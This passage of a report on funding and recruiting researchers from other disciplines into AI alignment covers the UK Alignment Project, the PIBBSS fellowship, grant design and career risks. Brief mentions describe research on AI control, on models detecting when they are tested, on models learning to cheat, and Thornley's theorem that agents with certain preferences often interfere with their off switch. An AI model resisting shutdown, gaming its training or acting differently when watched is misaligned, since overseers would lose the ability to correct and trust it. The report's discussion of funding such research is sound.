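Some of what Sloan had supported continued after its money ended. In 1986 San Diego founded a department of cognitive science, which could hire and promote people in the new field. Miller credits one of the smaller grants, to Michael Gazzaniga at Cornell's medical school, with starting cognitive neuroscience. Two other foundations later funded that subject on a larger scale. *Two Foundations Collaborate On Cognitive Neuroscience* (Pennisi) describes a $12 million programme in which more than a dozen universities competed for six three-year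 grants of $1.2 million each. Undergraduate teaching had also spread. *Undergraduate Education in Cognitive Science* (Stillings, 1993) reports that there were by then enough degree programmes for a workshop of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research, to survey a sample of them.

The Sloan Foundation probably sped up something that was already happening. *What was/is “Cognitive Science” (CS)?* traces the roots of the research programme to before 1945, and the centres at Harvard, Edinburgh and Sussex all opened before Sloan spent anything on the subject. A better test of the foundation's effect would compare the universities that won Sloan grants with similar ones that applied and lost.

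### The Alignment Project

The largest recent attempt to bring other disciplines into alignment is the Alignment Project, which AISI launched in July 2025 with governments, companies and charities as partners. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* lists 11 research areas:

- information theory and cryptography
- computational complexity theory
- economic theory and game theory
- probabilistic methods
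- learning theory
- evaluation and guarantees in reinforcement learning
- cognitive science
- interpretability (how models produce their answers internally)
- benchmark design and evaluation
- methods for post-training and elicitation (shaping a trained model and finding out what it can do)
- AI control (keeping a model from doing harm even if it tries to)

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* presents the agenda as questions for particular disciplines and directs readers straight to their own. This is a sensible way to recruit, because a cryptographer who has never thought about alignment can find a problem in familiar terms in ten minutes. She can also apply without reading the page for psychologists. Only one of the 11 areas, cognitive science, is mainly about people, and none belongs to philosophy, sociology or political science, though AISI also invited proposals on unlisted problems.

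UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, which is less than 8% of all applications and about 59% of the shortlist. The funded projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

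Most applicants were therefore rejected at the first stage, on the basis of a short form. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed 500 words for the problem, 500 for the deliverables and timeline, and 200 for the budget. Assessors had one week between the deadline and the first results. These limits are hard on proposals that combine disciplines, because a theorist and a psychologist have to explain two sets of methods in the space a specialist has for one, to an assessor who may know neither and has many forms to read.

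Shortlisted applicants got much more help. Each spent four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor, who was an alignment specialist. A panel independent of the sponsors then judged it. An economist with a good idea and little knowledge of AI would benefit a lot from a sponsor's help, but she had to get through the first stage without it.

The guidance listed relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use, and the team and its budget for assessors to consider. Collaboration between disciplines came under innovation and was encouraged "where applicable", so a good project from a single discipline could still win.

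AISI publishes a full list of awards. Eight of the projects have public descriptions that show who leads them and what they will do. AISI described three in its announcement. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, announced two, Stanford's department of management science and engineering announced two in *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, and ELLIS Institute (2026), based in Tübingen, announced one.

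| Lead researchers | Main discipline | Question |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | Can one part of a system check another's hypotheses in language that people can follow? |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping | Machine learning | Can models tell when someone is testing them? |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris | Economics | Which rules, incentives and memory limits make AI systems behave well? |
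| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli | Physics | Can a training method with predictable behaviour make models easier to steer? |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics | Can corrections during use stop a model from learning to cheat? |
| Bei Jiang | Statistics | How can testers estimate failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests? |
| John Duchi, Ben Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Statistics and engineering | What data does an AI system need to reflect people's honest preferences? |
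| Ben Van Roy | Engineering | How can training produce a dangerously misaligned system? |

Machine learning accounts for only two of the eight, so the programme seems to have brought in other disciplines. But those disciplines are all mathematical, and none of the eight descriptions mentions an experiment on people. The sample is small and unrepresentative. AISI says that the 60 awards include cognitive science, and universities with large press offices may publicise their grants more. Looking up the training of every lead researcher on the full list would take a day or two and give an actual count.

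The awards also show that a programme can be multidisciplinary even if its individual projects involve little interdisciplinary work. Bergemann and Morris can apply the economics of incentives to AI without a psychologist, but working within one discipline would not be enough for Irving's proof about debate.

The size of the awards is less clear. The government announced in February 2026 that the fund had £27 million available, while UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later reported that more than £27 million had been awarded in the first round. The partners also contribute computing time and advice. An average award calculated from these figures could be badly wrong, so the stated range of £50,000 to £1 million is a better guide for applicants.

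In February AISI expected to open the second round in the summer, but by August it had stated on its website that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. It still expected to offer other academic grants. A psychologist who turned down a job in spring to prepare an application would have had no second round to apply to. Founders should treat a promised round as uncertain until the funder publishes a deadline, and should not hire anyone based on the promise.

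### Other ways to divide the money

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, ran an early competition for AI safety grants in 2015, funded mostly by Elon Musk. It gave about $7 million to 37 projects out of nearly 300 applications. The largest award, $1.5 million, was for a joint research centre at Oxford and Cambridge, and the others averaged about $150,000. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute received one of these smaller grants, $250,000 for toy models of the problems that very capable systems might cause, according to Future of Life Institute's *Aligning Superintelligence With Human Interests*. Another grant paid for computer scientist Vincent Conitzer and philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, both at Duke University, to work together on building moral judgement into AI.

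In 2025 Schmidt Sciences announced $10 million for 27 projects in AI safety science, mainly in computer science. The average grant, about $370,000, can pay for a postdoctoral researcher and some computing for two or three years, but a second senior researcher from another discipline would use up much of it.

In the same year, the NSF instead gave $20 million over five years to a single institute, led by Brown University, that studies how to make AI assistants trustworthy, beginning with mental health. The computer scientist Ellie Pavlick directs it, and its members work at several universities in fields that include computing, cognitive science and law. The grant is nearly three times the size of the Future of Life Institute's entire 2015 round. The institute's members can start a study together without writing a new application, and they know they will still be working together when the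 results come in. But the programme funded no other team, so nobody in it is working on a different problem if this one turns out to be the wrong choice.

### How reviewers treat mixed proposals

The largest study of this question, *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016), examined all 18,476 proposals, funded or not, submitted to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme over five years. Applicants had labelled each proposal with codes for research fields and given each code a percentage. The codes form a tree in which closely related specialities share a branch and distant disciplines meet only near the root.

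The researchers used this tree to calculate how mixed each proposal was. A proposal split evenly between psychology and computing scores higher than one split evenly between two kinds of psychology, which are close together on the tree, or one that is 95% computing and 5% psychology. The more mixed a proposal was, the less likely it was to be funded, even after the researchers accounted for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of university.

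Mixed proposals might be weaker on average, for instance because the applicants have had less practice working together, so this does not prove that reviewers are biased. The effect on an applicant's chances is the same either way. But the funder should change the panel if the reviewers are at fault, whereas if the proposals are weaker, it should pay people to work together for a while before they apply.

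A British study seems to suggest the opposite. Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Interdisciplinary researchers attain better long-term funding performance*, analysed 44,419 grants that the UK's seven research councils awarded between 2006 and 2018. They compared researchers who had won grants across disciplines with similar researchers who had specialised. The interdisciplinary researchers published papers with less impact in the short run, but won more grants and more money in the long run. They were also more central in the network of collaborations and more often connected people who did not otherwise work together.

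Both results can be true, because one is about proposals and the other about careers. Suppose that a specialist's proposals succeed 20% of the time and a mixed researcher's 15%. Over ten years the specialist submits five proposals. The mixed researcher has contacts in two fields and more funders to approach, so she submits eight:

Specialist: 5 × 0.20 = 1.0 grant

Mixed researcher: 8 × 0.15 = 1.2 grants

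She wins more grants even though each of her proposals is less likely to succeed. (The numbers are invented, and neither study shows that mixed researchers apply more often.)

The studies also include different people. Sun and colleagues started with funded grants, so researchers who applied but never won one are missing from their data. If interdisciplinary researchers find it harder to win a first grant, those who succeed may be unusually able or persistent, and therefore likely to do well later. The British result is encouraging for someone who already has an interdisciplinary grant, but it is weak evidence about a psychologist's chances of winning her first.

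This makes the early years the best time for a funder to spend. A mixed team needs money most before it has a record, and a citation-based review after two or three years may judge it at its weakest.

### One centre or many grants

Many small grants suit a field where researchers do not know which approaches will work. If a funder backs 20 teams and 15 fail, it still has five results and has learned something about the other 15 ideas. But separate grants do little to make disciplines depend on one another. A theorist at one university and a psychologist at another can both finish their projects on debate and then find that the experiment did not measure what the proof assumes.

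Sloan's sequence avoids some of this. A funder with £3 million could give £100,000 each to ten pairs of researchers from different disciplines for a year, then put the remaining £2 million into the two pairs that had produced something neither person could have done alone. In the debate case, a pair might be judged on a written assumption about human judges and a pilot experiment to check it. Some projects would need a larger first grant, such as the neuroscience study that one of Bo and colleagues' interviewees had to abandon.

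A centre is the better use of funding when the work needs people to be together every day, or needs equipment and participants that several projects can share. For example, projects can share a pool of trained human judges, because recruiting judges again for every experiment wastes money and makes the results harder to compare.

### How long and with what restrictions

Alignment Project awards differ in length. Amii's two projects receive $165,000 each for a year, with an option for a second year, while the Tübingen grant pays for five full-time researchers for two years. A year is enough for a statistician who already has a method to test on language models, but it is too short for a doctorate, or for a psychologist who has to learn what the models do, get ethics approval, recruit participants and rerun the experiment when the first version goes wrong. Three years is a more realistic minimum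 for a new mixed team, and a funder can keep some control by reviewing the work after 18 months.

Sandberg concluded from the Future of Humanity Institute's experience that long, unrestricted funding is worth more than a large sum. Such funding is especially useful in multidisciplinary research, where the most useful collaboration may be one that nobody foresaw. But unrestricted money tends to go to the field of whoever runs the centre. If the director and most of the staff are computer scientists, they will probably have an urgent need for more computing every year and keep putting off funding a psychologist's post. A funder could therefore reserve part of the grant for salaries in the disciplines with fewer staff and leave those people free to choose their projects.

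AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they have reported on their milestones, and considers paying in advance only in exceptional cases. A large university can easily cover a month's salaries, but a new non-profit whose staff cost £25,000 a month has to find that money first, and needs £50,000 if one approval takes an extra month. Tying payment to milestones also discourages grantees from changing their plans. If a pilot study shows that judges misunderstand the task, the researchers should stop and redesign it, but they may then miss the milestone on which their next payment depends.

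### Who sits on the panel

The Alignment Project has seven expert advisers. Yoshua Bengio, Zico Kolter, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln are computer scientists, and Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a technical AI safety organisation. The other two study the mind: Marcelo Mattar is a psychologist and neuroscientist at New York University, and Sydney Levine studies moral judgement at Google DeepMind. This is a better mix of disciplines than at most machine learning conferences, but it doesn't include an economist, although the programme invites proposals on economic theory. Separate reviewers scored the proposals, so the advisers' disciplines don't show who judged which proposals.

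Even a panel with the right disciplines can work against mixed proposals if every member answers the same question. Suppose a psychologist gives a debate experiment nine out of ten, and a machine learning reviewer gives it five because it uses ordinary models. Its average of seven loses to a purely technical proposal that gets eight from each of two technical reviewers. The machine learning reviewer was right that the experiment contains nothing new in machine learning, but marked it down for lacking something it didn't need.

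A funder can fix this by asking each reviewer a different question. The machine learning reviewer should say whether the models are good enough for the experiment, and the psychologist should say whether the experiment would detect the error that worries the theorist. Someone who has done joint research should then judge whether the parts fit together. This needs at least three reviewers for each proposal, which is too expensive for 800 short applications but affordable for a shortlist of 101.

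The first stage needs a safeguard that takes less work. The funder could let applicants name the two disciplines their readers should come from, and advance a proposal if either reader strongly supports it. More weak proposals would reach the shortlist, but the full panel would still review them.

### How far company money constrains independence

AI companies help pay for the Alignment Project. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of the fund, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the project. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside researchers should explore theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans, and that such work will matter most if today's methods stop working. The argument is fair, though OpenAI also benefits from being seen to make it.

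OpenAI says that its grant does not influence how AISI selects projects. The timing supports this for the first round, because the money went to proposals that experts had already reviewed. But the programme's rules allow each funder in the coalition to score applications by its own criteria, so a company that joined before the next round could have some say in it. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Kolter was on OpenAI's board when he became an adviser, months before OpenAI announced its grant. Although none of this shows that anyone favoured a company's interests, the funder should publish who scored each award and who stepped aside because of a conflict.

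Companies that fund research can influence it more by choosing the topics than by making individual funding decisions. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by several large AI developers, manages the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees, following calls for proposals on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. These are serious subjects, and outside groups do the research. But a sociologist who wants to study how commercial pressure affects a laboratory's safety decisions would find no obvious place to apply, so she would not submit a proposal.

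Refusing all company money would also have a drawback, because companies control the most capable models, and an experiment on human judges is less useful if the AI debaters are two years out of date. A centre can accept money and access under a written agreement. The agreement should give the company no veto over appointments or publications, and should commit it to continuing access for the length of the project, even if the early results embarrass it. A short publication delay so that the company can fix a security flaw is reasonable if the agreement sets a limit, such as 60 days.

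The centre also has to be able to do without any one company's money. If a company pays for two posts out of 12, reserves or another donor can probably cover them for a year. If it pays for eight, the director will think about the company's reaction before approving a study, whatever the terms of the contract. Founders could therefore limit each company's funding to what the centre could replace for a year without dismissing anyone. A company should not pay for research that directly judges its own conduct.

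## Recruiting and training people from other disciplines

A grant can pay for a psychologist's post, but few psychologists know enough about AI safety to start work straight away. Somebody has to find suitable people, teach them about the field and help them to stay in it. The PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) fellowship has tried to do this with researchers from many disciplines since 2022. The organisation that runs it started in 2021 under the same name and is now called Principles of Intelligence, or PrincInt.

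The founders thought that people who study brains, ant colonies, markets or courts already know a good deal about intelligent behaviour in complicated systems, and that some of this knowledge would apply to AI. Fellows spend about three months on a research project, usually with a mentor who works on AI alignment.

### From application to symposium

The next fellowship begins in Cape Town in November 2026. According to PIBBSS (2026), applicants had to send a CV and a personal statement of 600 to 800 words by 20 July. Those who advanced developed a project proposal and found a mentor over several rounds of interviews. Because applicants didn't need a project when they applied, the fellowship is much easier for outsiders to enter than the Alignment Project.

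Mentors are scarce. The fellowship had 14 mentors for 20 fellows in 2022, and 11 for 18 in 2023. A handful of the 2023 fellows worked without a mentor. That cohort's organisers, Nora and Dusan, allowed this only if they liked the proposed research and had evidence that the fellow could work independently, and they think it went well (*Retrospective*, 2024).

Matching applicants with mentors gets harder as applicants become more senior. The *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*, on a small mathematics-based programme, describes applicants who were too advanced for the mentor to help. The choice of mentor also limits what a fellow can study. Bo and colleagues' interviewees described supervisors who discouraged human research, and a psychologist would be badly off with one of them.

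The organisers have changed the format several times:

| Cohort | Fellows | Where they worked | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | Remotely, with two retreats and an optional office in Prague | First cohort |
| 2023 | 18 | Remotely at first, then together in Prague for six weeks | Three progress reports and a public symposium |
| 2024 | 12 | Together in London for three months | A dedicated programme director |
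| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 planned | Cape Town | First cohort in the southern hemisphere |

Before the 2022 and 2023 fellowships began, fellows spent several weeks in a reading group on AI risk. In 2023 the organisers introduced progress reports, in which fellows stated a research goal and a plan, explained how the work might reduce risk, and guessed what could go wrong. The organisers believe the reports improved the amount and quality of the research. The 2023 programme took about one and a half full-time staff to run, plus some outside help.

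The stipend was $3,000 a month in 2022. PrincInt offered $4,000 a month plus help with housing for the summer of 2026 in London, while the Cape Town fellows will get $3,000 a month with accommodation, workday meals and a return flight. PIBBSS said in an appeal for donations that one extra fellow costs about $30,000 for three months. A stipend of $3,000 a month comes to $9,000 over that time, less than a third of the total, so a founder who budgets only for stipends will quickly run out of money.

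### Results and admitted mistakes

According to PIBBSS's retrospective, its first cohort, in 2022, had roughly five philosophers, four neuroscientists and cognitive scientists, four people from physics and complex systems, three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. The organisers judged that six to ten of the 20 fellows made interesting progress. They also believed that the fellowship had significantly changed what 12 of the fellows went on to do, since many had known little or nothing about AI risk before.

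Mentors mostly liked the PIBBSS fellowship. Ten of the 14 answered a survey in 2022, and eight of them thought it was at least as good a use of their time as what they would have done otherwise. In 2024, according to PIBBSS, six of eight mentors rated the outcome of their project at seven out of ten or higher, and eight of nine said they were pretty or somewhat likely to want to mentor again. These samples are small and include only mentors who had agreed to take part. Without a comparison group, nobody knows how many fellows would have moved into AI safety anyway.

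The organisers' accounts of their mistakes are more informative. In 2022, fellows produced too little that other people could read, and the programme taught them too little machine learning. It also attracted few people from legal and political theory, institutional economics and similar subjects. Some fellows' commitments to universities or employers took time away from their projects or influenced what they worked on. Two years later, fellows and mentors still wanted more technical help with experiments, a more cohesive cohort and more structured support afterwards. PIBBSS also regretted cutting the closing retreat to save money.

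Fellows from 2023 went on to publish papers, teach university courses on AI safety, join other programmes or safety organisations, or stay with PIBBSS as longer-term research affiliates. By 2026 the fellowship had more than 73 alumni, including some at Anthropic, AISI, Google, Oxford and Harvard. A founder would most like to know how many of the psychologists, philosophers or economists are still in the field, but PIBBSS hasn't published that number.

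### Three projects

Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor of mathematics at the University of Toronto, joined the 2024 cohort. His subject, geometric analysis, uses calculus to study shapes. As a fellow he worked on singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that some safety researchers use to study how neural networks develop during training.

In many textbook models, only one setting of the parameters fits the data best, but a neural network usually has many equally good settings. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input x by two adjustable numbers, a and b, and the right output is always zero. Any setting with a = 0 or b = 0 is perfect. These settings form a cross on a graph of a against b. Standard statistical formulas fail along the cross, most severely where its two lines meet.

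The statistician Sumio Watanabe found a formula that still works as the number of examples, n, grows:

F ≈ nL + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + constant

A learner that follows the rules of probability favours solutions with a low F. L is the average error on the data, λ measures the solution's effective complexity, and m depends on how the perfect settings cross. λ is 1 for an ordinary model with two parameters but only ½ for the cross, so the network behaves roughly as if it had one parameter.

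Researchers can ignore the constant if n is large enough, but log n grows very slowly and is only about 14 for a million examples. If two solutions fit equally well, have the same m, and differ by 0.25 in λ, that difference changes F by about 3.5, so a difference of 5 in the constants could reverse which one the learner selects. Liokumovich derived the constant and some finer terms, and extended a standard starting assumption in statistics, the Jeffreys prior, to such models. The constant depends on the shape of the set of perfect settings, so deriving it is a natural problem for a geometer. He planned to keep working with the safety researchers and perhaps to supervise doctoral students in the subject.

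Matthew Clarke came to the same cohort from biomedical research and worked on interpretability. He studied sparse autoencoders, tools that break a model's internal activity into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to something people can recognise, such as a mention of a city or a line of code. Interpreting the features one by one treats them as if they were independent.

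Clarke checked whether a language model's features are active independently of one another. In a hypothetical sample of a million words, two independent features that are each active on 1% of the words should both be active on about 100 of them. If they occur together 5,000 times, a researcher who looks at them separately may miss what they represent jointly. Clarke found that co-occurrence was heavy-tailed, so some combinations were far more common than independence would predict. A biologist asks a similar question about which genes are active together. Clarke only had to bring the habit of checking an assumption that others were making, not a biological theory of language models.

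The ordinary threat of a lawsuit can't deter a catastrophe so large that the company could never pay for it. To address this, Gabriel Weil, a law professor and 2023 fellow, proposed strict liability, under which a developer pays for harm even if it took care, together with punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. If a fault caused $1 million of harm but had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion, a court could add $100 million in punitive damages, the expected cost of the disaster that didn't happen. Weil could develop this idea with the skills he already had and write it up for other lawyers.

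Some knowledge transfers less well. One 2023 fellow concluded that methods from computational neuroscience can't simply be applied to AI models, and that some may be useless for interpretability. PIBBSS had noticed a similar pattern in 2022. Projects on general theories of agents, minds and complex systems made up about half the portfolio, and roughly half of those gained momentum. Projects that tried to apply other disciplines to present-day machine learning had more trouble, and the ones that succeeded tended to come from fellows who already knew some machine learning.

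### Whether the programme narrowed

After the 2024 fellowship, the organisers wrote that they planned to "better balance research direction diversity", which they described as the programme's usual strength. They did not say which directions had become too common, but the project lists suggest mathematics and machine learning. Judging by the main method in each project description, about eight of the 18 projects were in those fields in 2023, and about eight of 12 in 2024. The other four in 2024 were about cultural evolution among language models, machine consciousness, the nature of goals, and preparation for journalism.

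Several projects could go in either group, and with cohorts this small the increase could easily be chance. It is more telling that none of the 30 descriptions from the two years mentions an experiment on people. The tally also counts Clarke under machine learning although he trained in another discipline, so a programme can recruit from many disciplines and still produce a narrow range of research.

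There are good reasons to expect recruitment to drift toward technical fields. If fellows who know machine learning do better, organisers who care about results will want more of them. Mentors, who mostly come from alignment research, had the final say on admissions as of 2024 and will prefer people who can help with their own work. Recruiting also follows personal networks. In 2024, Nora and Dusan still believed there were lessons to learn from social systems, but they had made more headway among neuroscientists, evolutionary theorists and people who study dynamical systems.

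Funders can create the same pressure. Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, another training programme for AI safety researchers, donated $25,000 to PIBBSS. In his comments on the donation, he worried that PIBBSS was moving towards mainstream interpretability, perhaps because that would be easier to fund, and thought this would be a mistake. He also observed that large safety funders had moved towards applied technical work. Kidd may have wanted PIBBSS to do something different because MATS already supports such work, but that is also a reason for founders to take his concern seriously.

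The 2026 calls invite people from political and economic theory, linguistics, media studies and the humanities. But the longer-term posts that PrincInt advertised alongside the three-month summer fellowship in London were for mathematicians. These were salaried two-year postdoctoral positions at the Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto.

Liokumovich's project suggests that mathematics transfers well, and the organisers may be right to fund what gets results if they want to produce as much good research as possible in three months. But this policy won't supply the experimental psychologist that a debate project needs. A founder who wants social scientists could reserve five of 20 places for them. Before applications open, the founder should also recruit mentors who can supervise social science methods. Otherwise a psychologist may win a reserved place and then spend the summer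 learning to train neural networks.

### Programmes for one discipline

Iliad's *Announcing* describes two programmes in London that grew out of a pilot with PIBBSS and recruit only people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, theoretical physics and theoretical computer science. The Intensive, scheduled three times in 2026, is a month of teaching on subjects such as learning theory, interpretability and AI debate. Participants who do very well may go on to the Fellowship, three months of mentored research that Iliad runs with PrincInt.

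Teaching is much easier when students share a background. An instructor can present a proof in the first week and expect most of them to follow it, and the admissions committee can judge all applicants by similar standards. PIBBSS has to teach philosophers and physicists together, and any given lecture will probably be too easy or too hard for one of the groups. Iliad also separates the course from the research, so the organisers see people work for a month before assigning them mentors. But Iliad doesn't by itself make AI safety much less mathematical.

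In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, took the same approach with philosophers, bringing a small group together for about seven months. The group included Harding and Kirk-Giannini, who later defended the wide definition of AI safety, and Elliott Thornley, who used decision theory to study whether an AI system would let people switch it off. Thornley proved that agents whose preferences meet some innocent-looking conditions will often try to interfere with the off switch. An engineer who hopes that a capable system will not care about being off can use the theorem to see which conditions to give up.

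Philosophers in such a group can find weak steps in one another's arguments that a mentor from machine learning might miss. They also have a better chance of publishing where other philosophers will see the work. Kirk-Giannini and the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which gave the fellows a respectable outlet in their own discipline. But a group of philosophers can spend seven months on a problem without anyone telling them that they have misunderstood how current systems work. A founder could reduce this risk by giving each philosopher a technical partner to meet every week.

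### What mixed research does to a career

A three-month fellowship is a small risk for a student who then returns to her degree, but several years of research between disciplines is a bigger one. The best evidence on this is *Prominent but Less Productive* (Leahey, Beckman and Stanko, 2015), a draft of a study published in 2017. It analysed 854 scientists with doctorates from 52 American research centres that worked with industry, and about 32,000 of their articles.

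They measured how mixed each article was from the fields of the works it cited:

mixing = 1 − Σ sᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the share of references in field i, and sᵢⱼ is the similarity of fields i and j, from 0 for unrelated fields to 1 for the same field. The sum runs over every pair, including each field with itself. If an article's references are evenly split between two fields with a similarity of 0.8, it scores 0.1. If the similarity is 0.2, it scores 0.4. This measure is called the Rao–Stirling index.

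Scientists whose work was more mixed published fewer articles but received more citations. *The Perks and Perils of Interdisciplinary Research* (Leahey, 2018) reports that an increase of 0.10 in the index went with 9.6% fewer articles over a career and 6.2% more citations. In the 2015 draft, a scientist whose work was more mixed than that of 80% of the sample had about 24 articles and 297 citations, while one whose work was more mixed than that of only 20% had about 26 articles and 253 citations.

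Many people would accept losing two articles in this exchange. But the same draft also estimates that mixed work slightly reduces citations overall, once the model accounts for publishing less, which tends to reduce citations too. Mixed articles were also riskier, as scientists who published more of them had both more successes and more articles that hardly anyone cited.

In *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity*, Leahey and colleagues (2017) found little sign that reviewers were to blame for the lost productivity. Across 711 articles in two journals, more interdisciplinary articles did not spend longer under review. Among the scientists' working papers, those that were eventually published were, if anything, more interdisciplinary than those that hadn't been. They conclude that most of the loss happens earlier, while people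 are learning new material and trying to understand their colleagues.

Three results support this explanation. The loss was smaller for people who kept working with the same co-authors. It also depended on the distance between fields, since scientists who cited many closely related fields published more. And scientists who wrote separate articles in different disciplines seemed more productive, though this result was less certain. The direct evidence on communication is weaker. It comes from a survey about 68 articles, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

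The study has limits that matter for AI safety. It covered only scientists at centres with links to industry, most of them in science or engineering, and excluded anyone who had never published. It also counted only journal articles, while machine learning researchers publish much of their best work at conferences. Most importantly, it did not examine who got tenure, so it can't show whether extra citations make up for fewer articles when a university decides whom to keep.

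### The junior psychologist and the junior philosopher

Timing makes the loss worse for someone junior. Suppose a psychologist would normally publish six articles in a three-year postdoc. If she spends the first year learning how language models work and getting a new kind of experiment to run, she may publish four. Over 30 years nobody would notice the difference. When she applies for her next post it is a third of her record, and the citations that might compensate for it won't have arrived yet. (The study measured citations at least five years after the articles appeared.)

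Philosophers often have to do the learning alone. Leahey and a colleague interviewed 18 scholars in philosophy, history and literature who had won fellowships to train in a second discipline. Sixteen said that combining disciplines took extra mental effort, 14 that it took more time, and eight that they had published less as a result. One philosopher, Niels, had taught himself a branch of mathematics and said that this left what looked like a gap in his record.

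All 18 had tenure. That protected Niels during the gap, but a philosopher on a two-year contract with the same gap might have to leave the profession. Only three of the 18 complained about a lack of research money, while 11 felt that colleagues or administrators gave them too little support. An AI safety funder that offers a junior philosopher only a generous grant may therefore be solving the wrong problem.

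This doesn't mean junior people should stay away. Some will prefer a career at a company, a government institute or an independent centre, where psychology or philosophy departments don't decide who gets promoted. Before the project starts, someone who wants to be able to return to a university should know what her home discipline will expect and agree with her supervisor on how she will meet those expectations.

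### Ways to reduce the risk

The easiest way to protect recruits is for them to keep publishing in their home discipline. The psychologist in a debate project could write one article for psychologists about when people fail to notice a bad argument, and another with her colleagues about what this means for training AI. Leahey and colleagues' result on separate articles suggests that this need not reduce her output, although the first article will take time that might otherwise go to other project work.

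PIBBSS's organisers saw this conflict from the other side. In 2022 they thought academic incentives had led fellows to aim for papers when a quick forum post would have let other safety researchers read and criticise the ideas sooner. That was a fair criticism, but a forum post won't get a psychologist a job in a psychology department. One project from that cohort appeared at the Cognitive Science Society's conference two years later, which was probably worth the wait for a cognitive scientist. A founder can ask for a short public report after three months and still let the fellow develop the full paper for a journal, as long as the report leaves out anything the journal would refuse to publish once it was public.

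Joint appointments often bring two sets of meetings, students and expectations. Leahey and colleagues cite a study of Stanford faculty whose output fell when they took joint appointments. The departments should agree on a single teaching load and one promotion committee before the person starts. Leahey also suggests relief from teaching or administration and changes to promotion guidelines. Both place demands on the department. For example, somebody else has to teach the course.

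Postdoctoral posts with a university partner suit people who aren't ready for a permanent job. PrincInt's positions at the Fields Institute pay 70,000 to 90,000 Canadian dollars a year for two years, and the postdocs have mentors from both mathematics and AI safety. The salary alone costs about as much as three or four PIBBSS fellowships. The postdoc gets references from people whom mathematics departments trust, and time to finish difficult work. A psychologist would need a partner in psychology, because a reference from a famous mathematics institute would help her much less. The host must also allow such appointments, and the Future of Humanity Institute found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other faculties.

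Recruiting senior people first places the risk on those who can best bear it. The average PIBBSS fellow had about three more years of research experience in 2023 than in 2022. Experience rose again in 2024, and the organisers credit that rise with more complete research. A professor can also bring students with her, sit on appointment committees and explain to her department why a paper about AI debate counts as psychology. But professors can rarely leave for three months, and they may know little about programming. PIBBSS pairs some senior theorists with experienced machine learning engineers, which works but adds another salary. A programme that takes only senior people will also miss the students who have the most time to learn a second discipline.

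Support after the fellowship may be the most neglected remedy. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, an analysis of more than 600 current and former fellows of nine programmes, including PIBBSS, found that over 10% had gone on to another fellowship. A second fellowship may give a researcher who is changing fields useful training, but it may also mean she couldn't find a job. Kidd thinks people who connect theory with experiments need 12 to 24 months to develop, far longer than most programmes last.

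MATS offers some of its scholars a four-month extension. In 2024, 36 people took part, and 75% published their results in some form, including forum posts and code. MATS presumably extends the most promising projects, so the extension alone doesn't explain the publication rate. PIBBSS's affiliate programme is more extensive and costs about $50,000 per person for six months.

Extending fellowships leaves money for fewer fellows. With $300,000, a founder could give ten people a three-month fellowship, or give three people the fellowship followed by six months as affiliates. As with Sloan's small first grants, it makes sense to start with more people and then offer extensions to the two or three whose projects go best. The founder should tell fellows how many extensions there will be before they leave their current posts, and should choose who gets them at least a month before the stipends end,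 so that the others have time to find other work.

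## Getting the disciplines to work together

A psychologist and a mathematician can work on the same corridor for years without reading each other's papers. The technical researchers in Bo and colleagues' survey reported relatively little collaboration across areas. Part of the reason is that researchers often don't know which colleagues could help them. When people from different disciplines do meet, they may use the same words for different things or disagree about what would settle a question.

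### Why colleagues miss each other

Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether a model's explanations mislead people. She needs someone who can make the model produce misleading explanations on demand. A machine learning researcher two doors away could perhaps do this in an afternoon, but she can't tell that from his web page, which lists only papers on training methods, and he doesn't know she needs it.

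Researchers from different disciplines may both say "trust" and mean different things. A psychologist may mean an attitude that people report in a questionnaire, while a machine learning researcher may mean how often users accept the model's answer. People can say they distrust a model and accept its answers anyway, so the two researchers could draw opposite conclusions from the same participants. Words with very different meanings cause less trouble because people soon notice the confusion. "Bias", for example, can mean unfair treatment of a group or a number added inside a neural network.

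Disagreements about evidence can last longer. *An Evidence-Based Assessment of Research Collaboration and Team* describes how norms about methods and knowledge can differ sharply between disciplines and hinder collaboration. A psychologist would count an effect that appears in 80% of participants as strong support for a claim, while a philosopher would reject a definition because of one clear counterexample. A mathematician may want a proof, and a machine learning researcher may want to see the result on several models. All four could disagree about whether the same experiment had worked.

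### Ninety minutes at Harvard

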